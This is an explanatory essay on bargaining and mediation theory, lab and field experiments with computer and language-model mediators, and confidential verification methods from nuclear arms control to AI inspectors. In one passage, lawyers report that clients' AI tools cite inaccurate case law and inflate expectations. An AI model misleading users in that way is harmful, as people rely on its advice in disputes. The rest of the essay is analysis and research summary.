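If Fearon is right to doubt that secrets about strength explain many wars, the secrets that matter most in a crisis may be those that a confidential mediator is least able to handle. Replacing a human mediator with software would not change this. A human mediator who wants peace would be tempted to tell A that B is tough whatever B had said, so A would not believe the mediator. A program that followed a published rule might be more credible, but a soft B would then have a reason to lie to it and claim to be tough.

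The theorem shows what is possible, but direct talks may not achieve it. In the open conversation, both sides must go to war if either departs from the selected settlement, and each is willing to fight only because it expects the other to. Real governments might not manage such an arrangement without help.

Evidence on actual mediation partly supports the theorem. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed data on 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only passed information between the parties had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite Burcu Savun, who estimated a 40% chance of success for mediators with high levels of independent information and 1.4% for those with none. But Savun measured information by a mediator's diplomatic, trade and alliance ties with the parties, and those ties may also give the mediator leverage over them.

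In a laboratory experiment that they cite, 212 students negotiated over a border dispute modelled on the one between Ecuador and Peru in 1981. Only mediators who could offer rewards and threaten punishments improved the students' payoffs, but mediators without those powers also made agreement more likely. The theorem would not predict this increase in agreement if the students had already been making the best use of direct talks.

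### Secret strength

When the secret is military strength, whether any procedure can guarantee peace depends on how costly war is. Fey and Ramsay's condition is

*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>B</sub> − 1,

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the chances of victory that the strongest type of each side expects before it learns anything about its opponent. Put another way, what the two strongest types expect from war must not add up to more than the whole prize. If the condition holds, a fixed split can satisfy everyone. If it fails, no form of negotiation can rule out war.

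The rivals of unknown strength narrowly fail this test, because two strong parties together want 1.05 times the prize. If war destroyed a third of the prize instead of 30%, each strong party would expect exactly half the prize from fighting and would accept an equal split.

An outsider could also close the gap by adding 0.05 to the prize and giving each side 0.525 whatever its type. Fey and Ramsay note that the required subsidy can approach the value of the whole prize, so this remedy is realistic only if the sponsor is rich or the gap is small.

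Fey and Ramsay (2008), in *Mechanism Design Goes to War*, proved that a third party cannot make guaranteed peace any easier to achieve by taking away part of the prize from anyone who claims to be strong, as a way to discourage false claims. Guaranteed peace still requires giving every type as much as the strongest would demand, and the penalty leaves less of the prize to divide.

### Why the mediator's walk-out may not hold

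Under the best rule for the two rivals, the mediator walks out only when both report that they are strong, so each side learns from its departure that the other is strong. Both then expect 0.35 from war and would prefer an equal split, so neither wants the mediator to carry out the threat that kept them honest.

If two strong parties did settle at this point, the scheme would fail, because a weak party could claim to be strong without risking a war. It would expect 0.5625 from lying, compared with 0.4375 from being honest. Changing the mediator's other recommendations cannot fix this. If two strong parties always settle in the end, a weak party will be honest only if every mixed pair (one weak party and one strong) gets an equal split. But a strong party will accept an equal split only if at most three-quarters of mixed pairs get one, so the mediator cannot meet both conditions.

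In Hörner and colleagues' model, a walk-out works as an implicit recommendation to fight. Both sides following that recommendation can be an equilibrium, because either side can start a war alone, and a party that expects an attack gains nothing by holding back.

The same difficulty arises in trade as in war. The buyer and seller who missed a gain of 0.2 would like to try again, but if they expected a second chance, they would bid differently the first time. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) found that the best arrangements for honest reporting generally include some outcomes that both parties would later want to change. Those outcomes are ruled out if the parties can renegotiate.

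### Could a published program bind itself?

A human mediator who wants peace will find it hard to leave two parties who would both accept an equal split. A program might more reliably follow a rule that sometimes requires it to quit in such cases. Its owner could publish the rule, and the parties could run the program thousands of times on invented reports to confirm that it quits as often as the rule requires. They would still need to know that the owner could not change the rule during the talks, or rerun a session until the random draw led to a settlement.

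But the program can bind only itself. The model of Hörner and colleagues has a single mediator and ends when that mediator leaves, so what follows is an inference from it. In practice, after the mediator walks out, the parties could contact each other or open a session with a rival service. The new mediator would know from the walk-out that both were strong, and could recommend an equal split.

Even a second mediator that ignored the walk-out and applied the same rule again would give weak parties a reason to lie. Two strong parties would then settle three times in four instead of half the time, but a weak party that claimed to be strong in both sessions would expect a payoff of 0.5, still more than it would get by being honest. Cheap and plentiful AI mediators could therefore make each other less effective. Another attempt looks worthwhile once two strong parties are about to fight, but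 if weak parties expect it, they have less reason to admit their weakness at the start.

Companies might limit this problem by contract. They could agree to use one mediator and to each forfeit a bond to an outsider if they settled after a walk-out. Each bond would have to exceed the 0.15 that each side gains from a late settlement in the example, and the companies would have to be unable to settle in secret. States have no court to enforce such a bond, but two states that have begun to mobilise may each fear being attacked first, which could make a walk-out hard to reverse.

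### Parties who do not yet know their own values

The limits on trade assume that each party knows what a deal is worth to it before talks begin. In a lawsuit that raises new legal questions, neither side may know what its case is worth. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle diplomacy*, give the example of Ken Feinberg, whom a US judge appointed in 2019 to help settle the claims of more than 13,000 people who said the weedkiller Roundup had given them cancer. An experienced mediator can carry offers between the sides and also help each side judge its own position.

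In their model, the mediator controls how quickly each side learns its own value, which can make trade fully efficient. Suppose again that each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The mediator fixes a price of 0.5 and lets the parties learn about the most extreme values first, then move inwards. At time *t*, each party privately learns whether its value is exactly *t*, exactly 1 − *t*, or somewhere in between. Either party can stop the process at any moment and decide whether the sale takes place.

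A party does best to stop as soon as it knows its value. The other party's value must then lie closer to the middle, so the party that stops knows which of them values the object more, and the choice that is best for it is also the efficient one. A buyer that has not yet learned its value expects it to be 0.5, the same as the price, so it gains nothing by stopping early. If it waits, it can expect to end up with the object only if its value is the higher one.

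Under this procedure, the buyer with a value of 0.8 and the seller with a value of 0.6 do make a deal. At time 0.2 the buyer learns its value, stops the process and buys at 0.5. The seller knows only that its own value is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the price looks fair. But the seller loses 0.1 on the sale, and would have refused if it had known its value from the start. The procedure avoids the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit because the parties commit before they have the information that would make some of them object.

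Gottardi and Mezzetti show that efficient trade remains possible if the parties start out knowing a little about their values, but not if they know too much. Efficient trade is also impossible if the mediator must inform both sides in a single step, because they would then have to learn essentially everything to trade efficiently, and the original theorem would apply again.

AI might therefore make the method harder to use. If each side can get a detailed valuation of the case from its own AI system before the talks, the mediator no longer controls what the parties know about themselves. This is an inference from the theoretical model, and its strength depends on how accurate the valuations are.

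Whether bargaining fails can also depend on how ownership is divided at the start. Gottardi and Mezzetti cite an earlier result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer on partners who each own half of an asset. Even if each partner knows exactly what the asset is worth to them, a simple auction between the two can give all of it to the one who values it more. Neither partner knows in advance whether they will buy or sell, so they have less to gain by overstating or understating what the asset is worth to them.

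### Bargaining over many issues at once

Most commercial negotiations cover more than price. The parties may also have to agree on quality, delivery dates, guarantees and who bears which risks. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) shows that such negotiations can be efficient even when each side has a lot of private information about the separate issues. The parties must know enough about the total value of the best possible deal and be free to make sufficiently rich offers.

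Knowing the total gain available can help two sides find the best contract without directly disclosing their values or costs. Suppose a customer and a supplier both know that the best contract would create a gain of 10, but not which contract that is. Version X is worth 18 to the customer and costs the supplier 8, for a gain of 10. Version Y is worth 14 and costs 7, for a gain of 7. The customer offers to pay 13 for X or 9 for Y, which would leave it with 5 either way. The supplier would make 5 on X and 2 on Y, so it chooses X.

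The customer could offer less, but it could not justify a low offer by claiming low values. If no version would earn the supplier more than 3, the supplier would know that the customer was trying to keep at least 7 of the 10. In the sale of a single object, by contrast, the seller cannot tell whether a buyer who offers little values the object little or is bargaining hard. The total can be easier to estimate when there are many issues, because high and low values on separate issues tend to average out.

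Jackson and his co-authors stress that no planner has to design the procedure. The parties do not need a confidential mediator for this, though software could help by drafting and comparing far more packages than people could alone.

Experiments support the importance of letting bargainers trade several issues as a package. *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025) combined theory with laboratory tests and found that efficient trade was possible despite substantial private information if the negotiation format was rich enough. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023) found that people often agreed on the efficient set of issues without knowing the other side's value for each one, but that good agreements depended heavily on their being able to trade issues as a bundle. Giving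 the bargainers more information led to more agreements when there was little to gain, but it could also backfire because better-informed bargainers took more risks.

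## What has happened when computers and language models mediated between people?

A mediator can help negotiators by finding terms that would suit both sides but that neither has thought of, and by getting them to reveal things they have reason to hide or misstate. Mediation theory is mainly about lying, while recent experiments with language models are mainly about finding better terms. An experiment tests whether a mediator can overcome lying only if the parties know something the mediator doesn't and could gain by misreporting it.

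### A computer that followed the best rule

In a test of this kind, Casella and colleagues paid 144 people, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College, to play the game of two rivals of unknown strength. Each pair had 100 points to divide, which shrank to 70 if they fought. Each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a 1/3 chance in the rest. The software drew new pairs and new strengths every round.

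Everyone played 20 rounds under each of three arrangements. In direct talk, the two players told each other they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then each demanded a share. With computer mediation, they sent the same kinds of messages to a computer in confidence. The computer applied the rule that makes peace most likely in theory, and the rule stayed on a screen in the room throughout. With a human mediator, another participant read the messages and could recommend a split or walk out.

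| Chance of being strong | Result | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best possible in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| 1/2 | Peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| 1/3 | Peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

Confidentiality made weak players more honest, as the theory predicts. They were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their rival. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than with direct talk, and the human mediators did somewhat worse than either.

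The human mediators had no training and no published rule. Each earned 60 points if both players accepted a recommendation, 40 if the mediator walked out and 20 if a player refused. When each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong and both claimed to be strong, the human mediators walked out 36% of the time, compared with 50% for the computer. Weak players therefore risked less by lying to a human mediator than to the computer.

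### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

The computer's rule failed partly because many weak players still claimed to be strong, which made the computer walk out more often. In the sessions with a 1/2 chance of being strong, given how often players were actually honest, it would walk out of about 20% of negotiations instead of 12.5%. Refused recommendations account for roughly another 25%. Strong players who had reported truthfully refused more than a third of the equal splits the computer recommended to them.

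Those refusals made sense because the rule leaves strong players only just willing to accept an equal split even when everyone is honest. Casella and colleagues proved that every optimal rule that uses obfuscation has this weakness. With any lying at all, strong players should refuse every equal split, so the predicted frequency of peace drops suddenly rather than gradually.

Even complete honesty would not guarantee the best result, because the same rule has more than one equilibrium. If a strong player expects other strong players to refuse equal splits, accepting one makes a difference only when the rival is weak, and the strong player would rather fight a weak rival. So each strong player does best to refuse if the others refuse. If they all did, the computer's rule would lead to peace in only 56% of negotiations, almost the same as the frequency in the experiment.

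The players did not settle into that equilibrium. Strong players accepted nearly 60% of equal splits, far more than the theory predicts given how much lying there was. Only 5 of the 72 people in these sessions always behaved as the best outcome requires. The others had little to gain by changing. Given how everyone else played, 93% of participants lost less than 5% of their possible earnings through their choices when strong, and 64% did when weak.

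Obfuscation cannot explain the result in the sessions with fewer strong players, because the best rule there does not use it. In those sessions, strong players often told the computer that they were weak, or said nothing, and then refused its recommendation. They lost no points on average by doing this, because a strong player gets 70 points from a weak rival whether they settle 70/30 or fight. Only the weak rival lost points. Casella and colleagues suggest that strong players may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight, rather than leave that to a computer that might end the mediation.

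The computer in this experiment was already a reliable mediator with a public rule, so replacing it with a more intelligent program that followed the same rule would not fix the problem. More calculating players might not help either, because strong players who worked out their best response to the lying would have refused every equal split, making peace less likely. AI systems bargaining for their owners could have the same problem unless they could rely on one another's honesty. Casella and colleagues suggest adjusting the rule to break its exact ties, but they did not test this.

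Mediation has worked better in a simpler game. Casella and colleagues describe an experiment by Blume, Lai and Lim in which only one party had private information and the mediator deliberately blurred that party's messages. In the only equilibrium without a mediator, the messages conveyed nothing. Mediation made people more truthful and raised their payoffs moderately, though by less than was theoretically possible.

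### Improving a deal after it has been made

People also miss good deals because they don't notice them. A review of 32 studies found that in about one in five agreements, the parties failed to adopt an outcome that both preferred on some issue. In 1985, the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a remedy he called *post-settlement settlement*. The parties first reach a deal on their own. A third party then speaks to each in confidence and proposes a revised deal, which replaces the original only if both accept it.

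Disclosing a secret is safer once the price is fixed. A buyer who urgently needs a product will hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. After the price is set, the buyer can admit to being in a hurry, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. In an experiment by Onderstal and Yang, suppliers knew which location a buyer preferred for a project. When asked before the auction for the contract, 42% recommended it, but 94% of winning suppliers did afterwards.

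Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested Raiffa's idea with a language model as the third party. They recruited 344 people online and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web address. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the deal, then used both interviews to write a new proposal. It could see the deal and the negotiation transcript, but not either side's confidential instructions.

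Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. People in the mediated group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the other group. The mediated group also thought the agreement was fairer, but not clearer or easier to carry out.

The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 cases but added detail on other terms. Seventy specified when the sale would close or how the buyer would pay, and 65 covered the transfer of the web address and its fees. Before mediation, only 12 of the 75 deals had included any term besides the price.

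This experiment tested whether a mediator could find terms that the two sides had overlooked. The mediator never had to discover how much the buyer would pay, because the two sides had already reached a deal. It also couldn't help pairs who failed to reach one, so the result has little direct bearing on how to prevent a strike or a war. Parties who knew that a mediator would follow might also bargain differently at the start, for example by holding back concessions to trade later.

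It is also unclear how much the better terms were worth. Yang and Nyarko measured satisfaction and acceptance but did not score the agreements against what each party stood to gain. The comparison group had no interview after their deal, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that the new offer would benefit both sides. Many of the added terms might also appear in a standard sales contract. A comparison with proposals written without any interviews would show how much the confidential information contributed.

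Earlier computer systems did much worse, but they were judged by measured improvement in the deal, which is a stricter test than acceptance. Yang and Nyarko cite a 1997 trial by Rangaswamy and Shell in which 14 pairs with an improvable deal reached the post-settlement stage, and only three ended up with a better one. In a 2016 study by Gettinger and colleagues, 21 of 163 pairs did. Those systems scored deals using numbers entered before the negotiation, and the parties' priorities had sometimes changed by the end. The parties also had to reopen talks with each other to get the improvement. With a language model, parties can describe their current priorities in ordinary conversation and have the whole revision drafted for them, which may explain part of the difference.

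### Mediating an angry dispute

A mediator's task is harder when it joins before there is a deal. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) staged a quarrel over a basketball jersey. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. In all 164 disputes, a person played the seller and the language model GPT-4o played the buyer.

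Of the disputes, 59 had no mediator, 50 had a human mediator recruited online, and 55 had an AI mediator built on GPT-5. In the AI system, a smaller model decided after each message whether to intervene, and a larger one wrote what to say. Both kinds of mediator had the same brief instructions and could see how important each side had said each issue was.

Someone walked away from 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54% of those with no mediator and 58% of those with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. With about 55 disputes in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more, so it does not rule out a useful effect on impasse.

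The mediators differed most clearly in what they proposed. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. In one message, the AI proposed that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund, paying for shipping, or keep it for a partial refund. Either way, both sides would update their reviews. A human mediator told the parties only that both would "have to make some compromises".

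AI mediation also seemed to produce more total value than human mediation when the two sides cared about different things, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). As in the web-address experiment, any gain came from finding trades. The mediators already had both sides' stated priorities, so the experiment did not test whether they could get either side to reveal information it wanted to hide.

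Sellers also expressed less negative emotion after the AI mediator's messages, but not after human mediators' messages. The average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, another language model assigned these scores, and its scores did not always match human readers' ratings. The correlation was 0.58 for anger but only 0.03 for fear, which also counted as a negative emotion.

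The human mediators were beginners, so the experiment is weak evidence about how AI compares with professionals. Professional mediators often prepare each party separately before a joint meeting. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) studied this stage with 38 students who were about to act out a dispute between roommates. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a human one. The main measures were the students' own ratings of trust, confidence and preparedness, which cannot show whether the preparation leads to a better settlement.

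The evidence is mixed on whether people find it easier to confide in a machine. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2014 experiment in which people disclosed more when they believed their interviewer was a computer, and a 2025 experiment that found no difference between machines and humans.

### Mediation between language-model traders

When language models do the bargaining themselves, researchers can control exactly what each side knows. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues had copies of the same model trade two goods with each other. Each trader began with plenty of the good the other valued more and had instructions to maximise its own gain. In some runs a trader knew only which good the other preferred, while in others it knew exactly how much the other valued each good.

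More information sometimes made the traders worse off as a pair. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved 98% of the possible gains when each trader knew only the other's ranking, but 91% when each knew the other's exact values. The traders used the extra detail to demand a larger share, even when this reduced the total gain. Other models did better with exact values, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 72% to 86%.

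The effect was larger in an auction with three buyers and three sellers. When everyone knew everyone else's values and costs, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many worthwhile sales failed. The share of the possible gains achieved fell from 95% to 64% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% with xAI's Grok 4.7.

Erdogan and colleagues then gave the information to a mediator. They tested four models on 30 of the two-good markets. In each market, a third copy of the model proposed one trade, which each trader could privately accept or reject. When the mediator had the exact values, the traders came close to the largest possible total gain. When the traders had negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models had done worse with exact values than with rankings alone.

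These results support the case for a confidential mediator, since detailed information helped more when the mediator had it than when the traders did. But a mediator with little information did worse than traders who talked directly. The traders could learn what each other wanted over several messages, while the mediator had to base its only proposal on the information it had at the start. The mediator was also told to maximise the total gain, whereas each trader tried to maximise their own gain, so its success may owe as much to its goal as to confidentiality.

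The researchers gave the mediator the true values, so the traders could not lie to it about them. If the traders had reported their own values, each could have tried to get a better deal by exaggerating what it needed, as the eager seller does in Myerson's example. An experiment in which traders report their own values would show whether a language model can handle both problems at once. It would also need to score the results and compare them with direct talk, as Casella and colleagues did.

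### Evidence from real negotiations

The experiments with AI mediators offered participants bonuses of at most a few dollars. The best evidence on professional mediators working with much more at stake comes from the used-car trade. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) analysed 78,950 negotiations between businesses at six auction houses from 2006 to 2010. If the bidding for a car did not reach the seller's secret minimum price, an auction house employee telephoned the seller and the highest bidder in turn, carrying offers between them until one accepted or gave up.

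Some of the 119 employees in the data were far better at closing deals than others. A mediator at the 75th percentile closed 75% of deals, and one at the 25th percentile closed 41%. Part of this gap was because better mediators tended to get easier cases. After adjusting for the car, the auction price, the seller's minimum and the identities of both parties, Larsen and colleagues still found a gap of at least 22 percentage points. Chance alone would have produced a gap of about 6 points. The mediators had no detectable effect on prices, so the successful ones were not simply pushing one side to give way.

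The best mediators got agreement quickly. With mediators in the top third, the first party to respond accepted 67% of the time, compared with 34% in the bottom third. When that party did not accept, the talks continued 40% of the time under top-third mediators and 64% of the time under bottom-third ones. This fits the theory that a mediator must be willing to let some worthwhile deals fail, but it doesn't prove that the best mediators did so deliberately. They may just have been good at judging early which pairs would agree.

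These negotiations were only about price, so the mediators could not help by finding combinations of terms that the two sides had overlooked. The results are therefore more direct evidence than the language-model experiments on what mediators can do when each side hides what it would accept. For cars sold by rental firms, banks and other large owners, Larsen and colleagues estimate that the top third of mediators came close to the best outcome that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows. But the estimates are imprecise and do not rule out that weaker mediators created as much value from fewer sales.

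All of these negotiations had a mediator, so the data cannot show whether the parties would have done as well by talking directly. The data do suggest that an AI mediator that only matched a good human one, but did so every time, might close many deals that now fail because the mediator is less skilled. No one has yet shown that an AI system can do this.

AI systems have negotiated over real goods without a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, which Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025. About 70 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them, and the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

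In lawsuits, AI may be making settlement harder. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult AI systems arrive with unrealistic expectations, cite irrelevant or inaccurate case law and second-guess their own lawyers. These are anecdotes about advice to one side rather than mediation. But if AI advice leads both sides to expect to win, a neutral mediator will have to change those expectations before it can find a settlement that both would accept.

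## What changes if the mediator can check secrets instead of relying on claims?

Evidence can change expectations even when talk can't. In the theory so far, the mediator could rely only on the parties' claims about their strength, so it had to discourage lying by ending talks with some pairs that could have settled. Claims like these, which nobody can check, are *soft information*. *Hard information* is evidence that others can check, such as audited accounts or a weapon that inspectors can measure. A party can withhold hard information but can't fake it.

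### Why silence can give a party away

If strength is easy to prove, a party that offers no proof looks weak. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces this argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. Suppose a party's chance of winning a war is 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, all equally likely, and its rival concedes more to an opponent it thinks is stronger. If nobody showed proof, the rival would assume the average, 60%, so parties at 70% and 90% would show theirs. The rival would then assume an average of 40% for a silent party, so a party at 50% would show its proof too. Only the weakest party stays silent, and the rival can infer from its silence that its chance is 30%. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

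Unravelling would bring peace between the two rivals of unknown strength, even without a mediator. Every strong party would prove its strength, so any party that stayed silent would be weak. Equals would split the prize 50/50, a strong and a weak party would split it 70/30, and nobody would do better by fighting.

In practice, people don't always treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing information. Silence is also weaker evidence of bad news if the rival thinks a strong party might have no proof to show.

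Unravelling can also stop because the party that sees the proof would take all the gains. In the first worked example, a tough B gets 0.35 whether it convinces A or fights, so it would stay silent if showing proof involved even a small loss.

Ali and colleagues show that a party in this position can do better with evidence that is true but vague. Suppose a product costs its seller nothing, and a buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A seller who knows only this asks 0.5 and loses half of the possible sales. A buyer who proves an exact value is charged that amount and gains nothing. But a buyer who proves only that the value lies between 0.25 and 0.5 gets a price of 0.25, because the seller earns most by asking a price that every such buyer will pay.

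In the settings they study, the informed party can get as close as it likes to any result that a third party could produce by controlling what the other side learns. This weakens the case for a mediator when only one side has a secret. But someone still has to certify the range without disclosing the exact figure, which ordinary documents usually show.

### Proof that costs too much to show

A party may withhold proof of its strength because revealing it would make the party weaker. Japan's war plan in 1904 was such a secret. An army that shows how it would break through a defensive line also shows the enemy where to reinforce, and a government that produces an intercepted message alerts the enemy to change its codes. A company that opens its books to prove it can't offer more reveals its margins to a customer or union it will bargain with again next year.

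The difficulty is extreme with nuclear weapons. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn that leaked design details could help other states or groups build better weapons, and could undermine a state's confidence in its own deterrent if adversaries learned to model its warheads more precisely. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security.

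A mediator could examine the proof in confidence and pass on only its conclusion, or even less than that.

### The two rivals with confidential checks

The following calculations extend the model of Hörner and colleagues, whose mediator cannot check anything. Suppose now that a strong party can prove its strength to the mediator in private and a weak party cannot. The mediator treats anyone without proof as weak and applies this rule:

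| What the mediator finds | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both strong, or both weak | 50/50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70/30 in favour of the strong party with probability 1/4, otherwise 50/50 |

When the mediator can check secrets, both sides accept every recommendation, so the probability of peace rises from 0.875 to 1. Checking stops weak parties from claiming to be strong, so the mediator no longer has to threaten to walk out.

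A strong party gets 0.5 against a strong rival and an average of 0.55 against a weak one, or 0.525 overall, the same as it expects from fighting. It is just willing to accept an equal split, as under the unchecked rule, and it would gain nothing by hiding its proof and pretending to be weak.

| Arrangement | Chance of peace | Strong party expects | Weak party expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks, no proof | 80% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
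| Confidential mediator, no proof | 87.5% | 0.525 | 0.4375 |
| Confidential mediator, checked | 100% | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Public proof | 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Under this rule, weak parties get the whole benefit of checking. A strong party would rather prove its strength in public, unless doing so would reduce its payoff by more than 0.075 of the prize.

A mediator that can check secrets could choose a rule that strong parties like better, because peace is certain as long as it recommends 50/50 to no more than three-quarters of mixed pairs. If it recommended 70/30 to all of them, a strong party would expect 0.6, as with public proof, and its rival would learn that it was strong but not what made it strong. If it recommended 50/50 to half of the mixed pairs, strong parties would expect 0.55 and weak ones 0.45. A strong party that heard "50/50" would then expect only 0.467 from fighting, compared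 with 0.5 from settling. Without checking, the mediator could create such a margin only by accepting more war.

An imperfect check can be enough. Suppose the mediator misses some false claims of strength, and recommends only 30% of the prize for a party whose claim it rejects. Under the rule in the table, a weak party expects 0.525 from a lie that succeeds, 0.3 from one that fails and 0.475 from honesty, so it has no reason to lie if the mediator catches at least two in nine false claims. Rejecting a true claim is a more dangerous error, because a strong party would fight rather than take 30%.

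Checking also helps when the secret is B's cost of fighting, where a mediator relying on claims could do nothing. If the mediator recommends a demand of 0.65 only after confirming that B is tough, A has reason to believe it, and there is no war. When B is equally likely to be tough or not, A's average payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.775. But a tough B still gets only 0.35, so it has no reason to accept an intrusive inspection unless A offers it something in return.

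### How arms inspectors check without seeing

Arms control has long relied on inspections that reveal only part of what a state has. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile.

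Those inspectors worked for the other side, as is usual in agreements between two states. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 verification mechanisms in such agreements, and the parties inspected each other in 58 of them. Neutral inspectors are more common in agreements among several states, where treaty bodies or outside organisations ran 47% of the mechanisms. An AI mediator that inspected two rivals would therefore have few precedents.

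Before inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a warhead, they would have to know that the object was a real warhead, which they can't learn by counting trucks or missiles. National laboratories have worked on this problem with *information barriers*, automated systems that take sensitive measurements but display only a pass or a fail. Both sides then have to trust the barrier. The owner of the warhead worries that it might leak data, and the inspectors worry that it might pass a fake. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a modern chip may contain millions of parts too small for X-rays to show, so neither side can rule out a hidden function.

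Their solution is to avoid digital electronics. They built a barrier from about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 handle the raw signal. A neutron beam passes through the object, and the circuit counts neutrons only in two time windows that the parties have agreed on. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons in one window but not the other, so the ratio of the two counts depends on how much the object contains. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness, placed in the beam, stops inspectors from inferring the design from the measurement.

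In the test, plates of highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and a fake made of depleted uranium gave 0.482, a gap of six standard deviations. The test used simple plates rather than warheads and did not include fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. A saboteur could also tamper with the detector or the cables. To guard against doctored equipment, the inspectors could supply ten copies of the device and let the host take eight apart. A malicious substitution would then go undetected one time in 45, by Kowitt and colleagues' formula.

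Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. It borrows from *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic methods of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, used neutron detectors that store their count as bubbles. Suppose a detector would count 1,200 neutrons with nothing in the way and 700 through a genuine warhead. The owner secretly loads that detector with 500 beforehand, and loads the others in the same way. After a genuine warhead is inspected, every detector shows 1,200, whatever the warhead looks like inside.

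The owner might try to cheat by preparing detectors that match a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors to use on which warhead, including a reference warhead they have reason to believe is genuine, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. If they measure a fake with detectors prepared for a real warhead, the counts come out uneven and reveal something about the object, so cheating also puts the owner's secrets at risk. With ten warheads and a measurement that misses a mismatch 10% of the time, a cheating owner would escape detection 19% of the time in one round, and less often if the test were repeated.

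Philippe and colleagues tested the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party. Techniques for confidential checking have therefore been demonstrated, but they have no record of diplomatic success. They also reveal their result to the other side, while the mediator in the example would sometimes withhold it.

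### AI systems as inspectors

Software that learns from examples may not need a reference warhead. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu et al., 2025) describes a system from the China Institute of Atomic Energy. A plastic wall with a secret pattern of filled holes scrambles the neutrons coming from the object being inspected. A neural network then predicts from the scrambled readings whether the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium. So far the researchers have trained and tested the system only on simulations. According to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), one of the main hurdles was having to train and test it on sensitive nuclear data.

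The network also accepts loose uranium if its quantity and enrichment match those of the uranium in a real warhead. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the network protects the warhead's design, but it also means that a state could submit loose uranium and keep the warhead.

Language models could check a much wider range of evidence, including contracts, maintenance logs, design files and bank records. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator who suspects a company of storing customer data carelessly. The regulator and the company agree on a model and a question. The model reads the company's code and database, and the system around it releases only "yes" or "no". In a wage dispute, a mediator could similarly read a firm's accounts and tell the union only whether the firm could afford a particular raise.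 Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than cryptography's, because nobody can define a question in ordinary language precisely enough to prove that the answer is right.

*Auditor in a box* describes a working prototype that runs an openly available language model inside sealed hardware, following a plan that both parties have signed. The plan can limit the output to a single yes or no. If the model wrongly accuses a party, that party can submit further evidence, which the model also examines in private. Such an appeal would matter in the conflict example, where a wrongly rejected proof leads to war.

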